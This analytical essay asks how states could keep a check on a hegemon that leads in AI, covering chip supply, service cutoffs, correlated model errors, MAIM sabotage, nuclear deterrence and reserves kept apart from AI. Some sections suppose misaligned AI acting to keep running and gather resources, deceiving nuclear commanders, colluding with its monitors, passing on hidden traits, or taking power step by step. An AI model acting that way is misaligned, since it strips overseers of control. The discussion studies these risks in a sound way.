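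Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

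Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. China could therefore keep making AI chips under a complete embargo, at least while its existing DUV machines lasted, but far too few to match the United States.

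Estimates differ on who would lose most from a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt China's own chip production much less than Taiwan's, because an enemy could hardly stop Chinese production without bombing the factories. They could both be right, because Epoch AI looked at all the goods that need chips, while the post is about chip factories. China might lose much of its electronics trade and still be one of the few countries able to make AI chips.

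### Who holds the computing power

A state that cannot make many chips may already own enough to be useful. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18 per cent elsewhere. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

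Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China AI chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, and as much computing power as Nvidia makes in eleven days at its 2026 rate. The smuggled chips will keep working whatever the American government does, but a determined government might close the smuggling routes.

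A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Almost the same share is located in the United States, but location and ownership differ because American companies also own data centres abroad. A European government could seize an American data centre on its own soil, but the owner might already have locked the software remotely.

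The best-known AI developers own little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and that Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. Either company could lose one supplier and keep operating at a smaller scale. But all five suppliers are American, so a hostile US government could cut off both developers at once.

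A country that could get no new chips would fall behind long before its old ones wore out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a country has 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power and can buy no more, while everyone else's stock grows at that rate. After one year it has 10 units out of 235, or about 4 per cent, and after two years 10 out of about 573, or less than 2 per cent. Breakdowns would matter much less, since a country that lost a tenth of its chips every year would still have about 8 of its 10 units after two years.

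On these assumptions, a country that was cut off could run its existing AI for several years but would be a serious rival for only one or two. China would decline more slowly because Huawei would still be producing chips. The estimate also assumes that the leader keeps growing at the recent rate, which it could not do if the same crisis stopped production in Taiwan.

### Services that a supplier can switch off

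Companies that rent software or computing power can lose it suddenly. The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company later that month. S&P Global reports that Nayara, which owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, lost access to its own data as well as to software tools. Its staff also lost their email, and according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, the company switched to an Indian provider as a stopgap.

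Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Rediff (2025), the Indian provider's own news site, reported that Microsoft cut off the services on a Monday and restored them that Wednesday, before the judges took up the case. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* includes Microsoft's confirmation. An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer in India, so a customer may have to worry about more governments than its own and its supplier's.

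The refinery kept running, but at a lower rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cutback to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, not to the loss of Microsoft's software. People could still run the plant without email, but if rented AI ran the plant, the same suspension might stop it within hours.

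Two other incidents are less well documented. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his official Microsoft email. According to Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026), Microsoft denied cutting him off and blamed the Court, but Dutch journalists later reported that the company had suggested what the Court should do. In the second incident, according to pb.pl's *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec. USA mogą sparaliżować ich gospodarkę jednym kliknięciem* (2026), an article about Germany's dependence on American technology, the US Commerce Department briefly blocked foreign users from Anthropic's flagship models in June 2026, but this caused no losses.

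How long a customer can last after being cut off depends on what it rents. A firm can replace its email in a day or two, but it usually needs months to move its records and specialised software, and it cannot start moving them if it is locked out. A firm that uses a rented model for simple tasks could switch quickly to another company's model, but if the American government ordered the cutoff, the order would probably cover other American models too. Firms that already ran a copy of a model on their own machines would be much safer.

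### How far behind open-weight models are

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A government or company that has a copy can keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Closed models can be run or rented out only by their developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025 and by about four months between January and May 2026.

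Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. They come from Epoch AI's own cybersecurity tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), and *How far behind are open models?*, which compared scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
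| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 |

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them to questions they can see, which would make the shorter estimates of their lag too low. Cybersecurity matters especially because the holder of a reserve would have to keep a hostile AI out of its own computers. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a hostile developer's real lead would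 be longer.

A short gap between open-weight models and the leader's model does little for a holder with few chips. Suppose the leader has 1,000 chips and the holder has 40, roughly the ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. The leader's model does a job in one hour on one chip, and the holder's older open-weight model takes an hour and a half. The leader then finishes 1,000 jobs an hour and the holder about 27. With the leader's model, the holder would still finish only 40, so most of its weakness comes from the shortage of chips.

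Being able to run many copies of a model matters less for tasks where a few successes are enough. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A small state with such a model could do real damage to a much stronger one. The small state would find it harder to run its economy and defend its networks at the same time, because those tasks need many copies of the model running all day.

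The gap might also grow once the leader turned hostile. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*), but a leader could make this harder by closing its service to them. A downloaded model would still run as well as before, but its holder would have to train a successor or hope that someone else published one. Training a successor takes far more computing power than running a few copies of the existing model.

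### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Models from rival companies can make the same errors. When they do, using a second model to catch the first one's errors gives less protection than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

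On the smaller leaderboard, called Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the larger one, hosted by the company Hugging Face, most questions have ten options, and pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

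Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing.

Some of the agreement may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. Suppose two good models are both marked wrong on the same 15 questions out of 100, but the official answer to 6 of these is wrong and both models gave the correct one. If they agree on those 6 and on a third of the other 9, they agree on 9 out of 15, which is also 60 per cent. Faulty answer keys could account for a larger share of the apparent errors of better models, so they might explain part of the finding about accuracy. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because agreement was well above chance among weaker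 models too.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently and at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, which independent human recruiters would have noticed too. Still, if one model undervalued an applicant, applying to other firms helped much less than the number of firms would suggest.

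Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A state that relied on a second AI to inspect the first would miss the mistakes that both make.

Kim and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Wenger and Kenett found in 2025 that models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Goel and colleagues, using a measure of similarity that accounts for each model's accuracy and the probability it gives each answer, likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models trained on much the same text by similar methods can be expected to converge even if their makers never cooperate.

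### Traits passed from one model to another

Distillation gives models another way to become alike, because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its opinions and habits along with its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues tested whether this could happen even when the answers seemed unrelated to the trait being passed on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and bringing them into its replies.

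Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in a small Gemma model from Google. If the effect were common, a leading developer could pass a hidden preference to everyone who trained on its models' output, and nobody could find the preference by reading the training data.

However, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student started from different base models. Their explanation is that two copies of the same model store information in the same way, so a small change that helps the student reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other behaviours. The 2026 paper describes the effect as a by-product of LoRA, a training method that reduces computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged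 and adjusting a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA also explains the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Because of these limits, a model that a country trained from scratch would probably not pick up hidden traits this way, even if the country used some of the leader's output. A country that downloaded the leader's open-weight model and trained it further on the leader's data would be more exposed. Both countries' models could still copy the leader's visible opinions and mistakes, since ordinary distillation works between models of different origin.

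## Rival states as a substitute for an outside power

Most countries depend on a few suppliers for their AI, so no outside power is ready to check the leader. Several writers suggest that states inside the system could do this instead. Rivals could threaten to sabotage a project that got too far ahead, middle powers could pool their resources, and nuclear states could keep their weapons under human command.

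Past rescues suggest that a good substitute for an outside power would be independent of whatever it has to restrain, able to act before it is too late, and unlikely to become the next hegemon. Persia could pay for a Spartan fleet because Athens did not control Persia's money, and the ships arrived while Sparta could still win. Rome also intervened in time, but then ruled the Greeks it had helped.

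### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

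Under nuclear deterrence, a state lets its rivals own weapons and threatens to retaliate only if they use them. Under MAIM, a state has to act while its rival is still building its AI, because it might be helpless afterwards. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

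*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and an even chance of success, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the victim could not retaliate, D would be zero and a prize of 20 would be enough. The paper holds that the loser of a race to AGI would have no way to retaliate. The threat of sabotage is an attempt to make racing costly before anyone has won.

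Suppose the United States is ahead in AI and China wants to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Chinese spies would have to discover the recursion, and Chinese leaders would have to believe them, agree on a response and warn Washington. If the warning failed, China would start with mild sabotage and escalate. It would have to succeed before American AI could protect the project.

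Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If the recursion took eight months, and China needed three to confirm the reports and two to decide and give a warning, China would have three left to apply pressure. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. In that case, China would still be checking the reports when the recursion ended.

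Spies might also look for the wrong signs. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are easier to track than better algorithms, which can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A state that watches only data centres could miss such an advance, or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance.

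False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of starting a bid for dominance in any quarter. Spies detect a bid 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the quarters without one. About 85 per cent of their alarms would then be false. A government that waited for more evidence would make fewer mistakes but would have less time to act.

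It may not even be clear what counts as crossing the line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a leader to advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. This is already a practical difficulty, since METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic but had not fully automated it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is imperfect because everybody would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory can hand its research over to AI in secret.

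Critics also doubt that a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this does not matter, because a wrecked project has failed no matter who wrecked it. They are right that anonymous sabotage can slow a rival. But they also want early attacks to serve as warnings, and a warning does little good if the victim does not know who sent it or what would satisfy the sender. The victim might also blame the wrong country.

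### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes between *denial*, which deters an action by making it likely to fail, and *punishment*, which deters it by threatening retaliation even if it succeeds. MAIM starts as denial. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, because developers could rebuild from an earlier version. In exercises where players represented the American and Chinese governments, both sides often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed the work but never stopped it. If denial fails, a state has to threaten wider punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

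Delay is more useful for preserving a balance between states than MIRI's criticism suggests. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. If the leading state were delayed by six months, a rival that far behind could catch up, as long as its own work continued. But if both states then built a misaligned AI, the delay would have helped only if researchers had used it to make AI safer.

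Physical attacks would do more damage and carry more risk. In an early critique of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that constant fear of an attack could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

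Iran has shown that states will attack data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Euronews (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. According to Kahn (2026), the attacks put all three out of service and disrupted banking and payments. This is only weak evidence that China would strike the United States, because Iran was already at war and the buildings stood in countries without nuclear weapons.

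The threat also weakens as developers spread out or protect their computers. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to bury because they produce so much heat, and that their owners depend on fragile chip supplies. But a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to look for alternatives. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to everything except missiles, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or building large data centres, which are easier to see. States would then also have to give up some harmless uses of AI.

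Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. The figures are guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

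Two RAND proposals would make states harder to attack instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while protecting their own and preparing society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend building resilience rather than racing to be first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure.

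These proposals are closer to nuclear deterrence, but they make a runaway leader harder to stop. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no state gains a decisive lead at any one moment. If he is wrong, the leader's well-protected project could continue while the other states kept their promises.

China and the United States are each independent enough of the other's developers to threaten them. Neither would check AI well if it used similar AI systems to watch the other, since those systems might miss the same signs or cooperate secretly, as in *AI 2027*. Timing is the greater weakness, because a state must act after the evidence becomes convincing and before its rival becomes too strong. A state that crippled its rival through sabotage and kept building could also become the next hegemon. To prevent this, Hendrycks and Khoja propose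 inspection and mutual vulnerability, which would have to restrain the winner of a round of sabotage as well as the loser.

### Coalitions of middle powers

China and the United States would protect other countries only when it suited them. Several writers therefore want middle powers to build AI together. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries seeking alternatives to American and Chinese technology. A deal between Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, prompted the article.

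The most ambitious plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, comes from researchers at Oxford. It argues that these countries could produce leading models within a few years if they pooled their current and planned computing power with whatever more they could soon obtain. It adds that they would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up. Ben Harack, who worked on the plan, said in an interview with the University of Oxford that middle powers could be "a strong third voice" if the world split into two AI blocs.

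*Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) offers two precedents. AI laboratories and cloud companies from several countries pooled computing power to support Apertus, an open Swiss model. In the 1970s, European governments built up Airbus to compete with Boeing. Airbus did become Boeing's equal, but it took until 2003, more than thirty years after its founding, to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year. Airlines keep an aircraft for decades, so a latecomer had time to win them over, whereas AI developers replace their best models every few months.

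Governments have so far promised much less than such a plan needs. Canada committed C$2 billion to computing for AI in 2024. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent to cooperate on AI in December 2025, but it did not commit either country to buying computers.

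Brookings, an American think tank, expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day, much of it for AI. Canada's programme, spread over several years, equals less than a day of this spending, and the European fund equals about twelve days. Five gigafactories would hold about as many chips as Nvidia makes in a month at its 2026 rate. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match the American companies' spending.

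A small third party can still decide a contest between two larger rivals if they are nearly equal. If the rivals have 45 and 40 units of power, a third party with 15 can make either side the stronger. But the United States has so much more AI computing power than China that all the other countries together could not tip the balance by joining China.

Writers disagree about whether such countries need leading models. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), an article from the British defence think tank RUSI published by WiredGov, argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that Britain and Canada should therefore cooperate on putting AI to use. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country that wants real independence must compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". Leicht admits that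 this is hard even for rich companies, noting that Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic.

RUSI is probably right about most hospitals and factories, and Leicht is probably right about a hostile superpower. A hospital can use a model that is six months old, but a country defending its networks against the leader's best model may not be able to. A coalition that built only applications would still need other countries' models. If it rented them from American companies, it would depend on the country it might need to resist. Downloading Chinese models would leave it less exposed to a sudden cutoff, but it would still depend on Chinese developers for new ones.

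Middle powers have more influence over the supply of chips. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the world's advanced memory. If these countries bargained together, they could threaten to withhold machines and parts from a government that abused its lead. But the leader's existing chips would keep working, so a cutoff would take effect slowly. The United States could respond by cutting off its own components, software or military protection.

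It could also make a separate offer to one member, as Qin did with Chu. A country that received cheap computing power or a security guarantee might leave resistance to the others. A country that hosts data centres may gain little control over them. The Emirates, for example, suffered an Iranian attack on data centres they hosted, although Amazon owned the machines.

For now, such a coalition would be a customer with some bargaining power. It could act in time only if its members built their data centres and trained their staff before a crisis, because they could not catch up during one. It is less likely than China or the United States to become a hegemon, since its members have separate governments and armies. If they built a leading AI together, they would have to make sure no single government or company could take control of it.

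### Nuclear forces under human command

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting countries from much richer rivals. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even a state with AGI could not rely on disarming a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at once, without a realistic test beforehand. The rival could keep its command system off all outside networks, choose its moves at random, and find ways to deliver weapons that missile defences could not stop.

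North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, but American superiority has not persuaded it to give up its weapons programme. Nuclear weapons are good at protecting a government's survival but poor at making another state change its behaviour. A nuclear state could therefore probably deter a foreign army equipped with advanced AI, but it would find it much harder to force a foreign company to stop training a model.

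Fearon discusses states that use AI and says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims. A misaligned AI would have no citizens or capital city to lose. But Rendall and colleagues note that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to keep running and gather resources. It would need chips, electricity, and people or robots to maintain them, and nuclear weapons could destroy all of these.

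*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models such a confrontation as a game. The AI stays peaceful if

Δ = V(confront) − V(cooperate)

is below zero, so that it expects less from fighting than from cooperating. Suppose peace is worth 40 to the AI, victory 100 and defeat nothing. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 90 and Δ is 50, so it fights. If nuclear forces could cut that chance to 30 per cent, fighting would be worth 30 and Δ would be −10. The weapons would then work by denial, without any need for the AI to fear death or care about anyone who might be killed.

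An AI that could run in many places would be hard to defeat in this way. If it had copies at twenty sites, and each strike had a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, the chance of destroying all twenty would be about 36 per cent. But a surviving copy would be weak if the strikes had also destroyed most of the chips and power stations it needed. Nuclear forces would therefore be most useful early on, while the AI still depended on large data centres and human workers, and less useful once it had automated factories in many countries.

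People would also have to be willing to fire. Many data centres stand near towns, and people depend on the same electricity and networks as the AI. A Chinese strike on an AI in the United States would kill Americans and might bring American retaliation, even if the AI was a danger to both countries. The AI could make a strike even less likely by keeping people comfortable and taking power in small steps. Commanders might risk millions of lives to prevent extinction, but they would hardly do so because a government had begun to take an AI's advice too often. Nuclear weapons therefore offer almost no protection against the gradual loss of human power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

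A nuclear force can depend on AI even if a person controls the launch. Its commanders need warnings, intelligence and working communications, and an AI that supplied these could mislead them, as the misaligned systems in *AI 2027* do. Fearon admits that he would have no answer if an AI could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear command. A nuclear force would be a better check if its officers could confirm an attack and receive orders without AI, even if that made them slower.

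A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, so any delay would come mainly from the people deciding whether to launch it. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent. The AI might know this and act first, and people who expected that might try to shut it down sooner. The confrontation model therefore has two stable outcomes, in which either both sides hold back or both attack. A threat to destroy every advanced AI could lead a system that would have cooperated to attack instead. Threatening only systems that seize weapons or refuse to be shut down would be safer, but commanders would have to recognise such acts in time.

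Nuclear forces alone are unlikely to make their owner a hegemon. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of most of eastern Europe in those years. That could change if an aligned AI helped one state disarm all the others. The state that had saved people from a misaligned AI would then have no nuclear rival.

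## Reserves kept apart on purpose

Governments could also deliberately create an outside reserve by keeping some people, computers or settlements separate from the AI systems that run everything else. Such a reserve might only preserve part of a society through a disaster, or it might be strong enough to defeat whoever caused it. Portugal needed both kinds of help in the Napoleonic Wars. When French troops approached Lisbon in 1807, the royal court sailed to Brazil under British escort and governed from Rio de Janeiro. The monarchy was safe in Brazil, but a British-led army had to drive the French out of Portugal. Most of the reserves that people have proposed for the future could preserve part of a society, as Brazil did, but few could defeat an attacker.

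### Running essential services without AI

The United States Navy has revived navigation by the stars, a skill that machines had replaced. Arneson (2015) explains in *Charting a New Course* that the navy's university training programme stopped teaching it to officers in 2000, and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. The academy resumed in 2015. Its students also learn how an enemy could jam or hack electronic navigation, although Arneson considers cyberattacks a less likely cause of failure than ordinary faults.

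The revival was modest. Students spend three hours on the subject in class, and nearly 600 of them practise it at sea during summer training. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* quotes an officer named Rogers, who studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 and then served on a cruiser without ever needing a sextant. Rogers estimates that a skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within a mile and a half, while satellite navigation is accurate to within feet. Orders alone do not keep the skill alive. The Coast Guard requires crews of its largest ships to stay proficient, but most sextants get more attention at the annual inventory than from officers on watch, according to a critical article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

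Skills may also fade in people who still do the job every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. A different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall, according to the review. If AI caused even half of it, keeping experienced staff on the payroll would not preserve their skills unless they also practised regularly without AI.

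Through a programme called CI Fortify, announced in May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is asking operators of power, water and similar systems to prepare for a conflict in which enemies attack their control equipment while communications are failing (Crowell & Moring, 2026). CISA wants operators to assume that intruders are already inside their networks and that they may be unable to rely on the internet or their suppliers, according to SecurityWeek. They should be able to disconnect and keep essential services going for weeks or months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also wants them to practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

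Isolation is harder than it sounds because a plant may depend on an outside computer even for the time. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice for water companies, advises them to find and remove such dependencies and to keep a paper copy of the plan, but operators are free to ignore this advice.

CISA had cyberattacks in mind, but the same preparations would help if a supplier switched off a country's AI or if the AI became hostile. The main expense is extra staff. Suppose a water company needs 20 operators with AI and 100 without it, but 40 could keep clean water flowing without AI if they did nothing else. The company would have to employ 20 more people than it normally needs and regularly have all 40 work without the AI. Companies under competitive pressure would probably cut the extra staff, so governments would have to pay for them or require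 companies to keep them.

A country that can run its water, power and food supply by hand is harder to blackmail, because switching off its AI would do less damage. This helps protect it against a hegemon but would not let it defeat one, since an army without AI would be at a severe disadvantage against an army whose AI still worked. But if a failure affected both sides, such as a fault in a model that everyone uses, the side that had practised working by hand might be stronger for a time.

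### Separate computing sites and models

A reserve that could fight would probably need its own AI. A state or coalition could keep data centres with no link to the leader's networks, and have its own staff train a series of models there on different data and chips. This would protect it if a supplier cut off service, or if the models most people used all shared a hidden flaw. China has come closest, though it still depends on some foreign parts.

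Engineers have long built separate backups for smaller systems. On the American space shuttle, four computers ran the same flight software and a fifth ran a simpler program written by a different company, so that a single programming error could not disable all five. No crew had to switch to the backup in flight during the shuttle's thirty years of service.

However, systems built separately can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. AI models from rival companies also share many errors, so the reserve's models would need different training data as well as different staff. That is difficult when every developer trains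 models on text from the same internet, which now includes a great deal of text written by the leading models. A state could use only older text and its own records, but it would probably get a weaker model. It may have to choose between an independent reserve and one nearly as good as the leader's AI.

The reserve would also be expensive to maintain. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, the reserve has to add 1.5 times its starting computing power to keep its share. Its staff could fall behind if they could not work with researchers at leading companies, and the best might leave.

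Regular use would keep the staff in practice, and the state could recover some of the cost by renting out the computers. But each customer would need a connection, which would give an intruder a way in. A safer compromise would be to use the reserve for government work that can stay on a closed network, such as checking the leading models for hidden faults.

This reserve has the best chance of restoring a balance of any that a government could build in the next few years, because its strength would be of the same kind as the hegemon's. It would have to be very large to win a war by itself. A smaller reserve could still protect its owner's networks and give a coalition trained staff and a trustworthy model from which to expand. A missile could destroy the reserve's buildings, so it would not be out of the hegemon's reach as America was out of Napoleon's. The owners would also have to make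 sure their AI was not misaligned.

### Refuges on islands and elsewhere

A refuge is a place where some people could survive a catastrophe and help others recover from it. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building one as a bet that the catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help in a way that survivors elsewhere could not.

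Beckstead thinks refuges would fail against a hostile AI, which would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. He also leaves totalitarian rule out of the analysis, partly because refuges would do little against it. These are the two dangers against which a closed world most needs an outside power. Refuges would help more against engineered pandemics, failed harvests after a nuclear war, and social collapse, any of which might follow from a war over AI.

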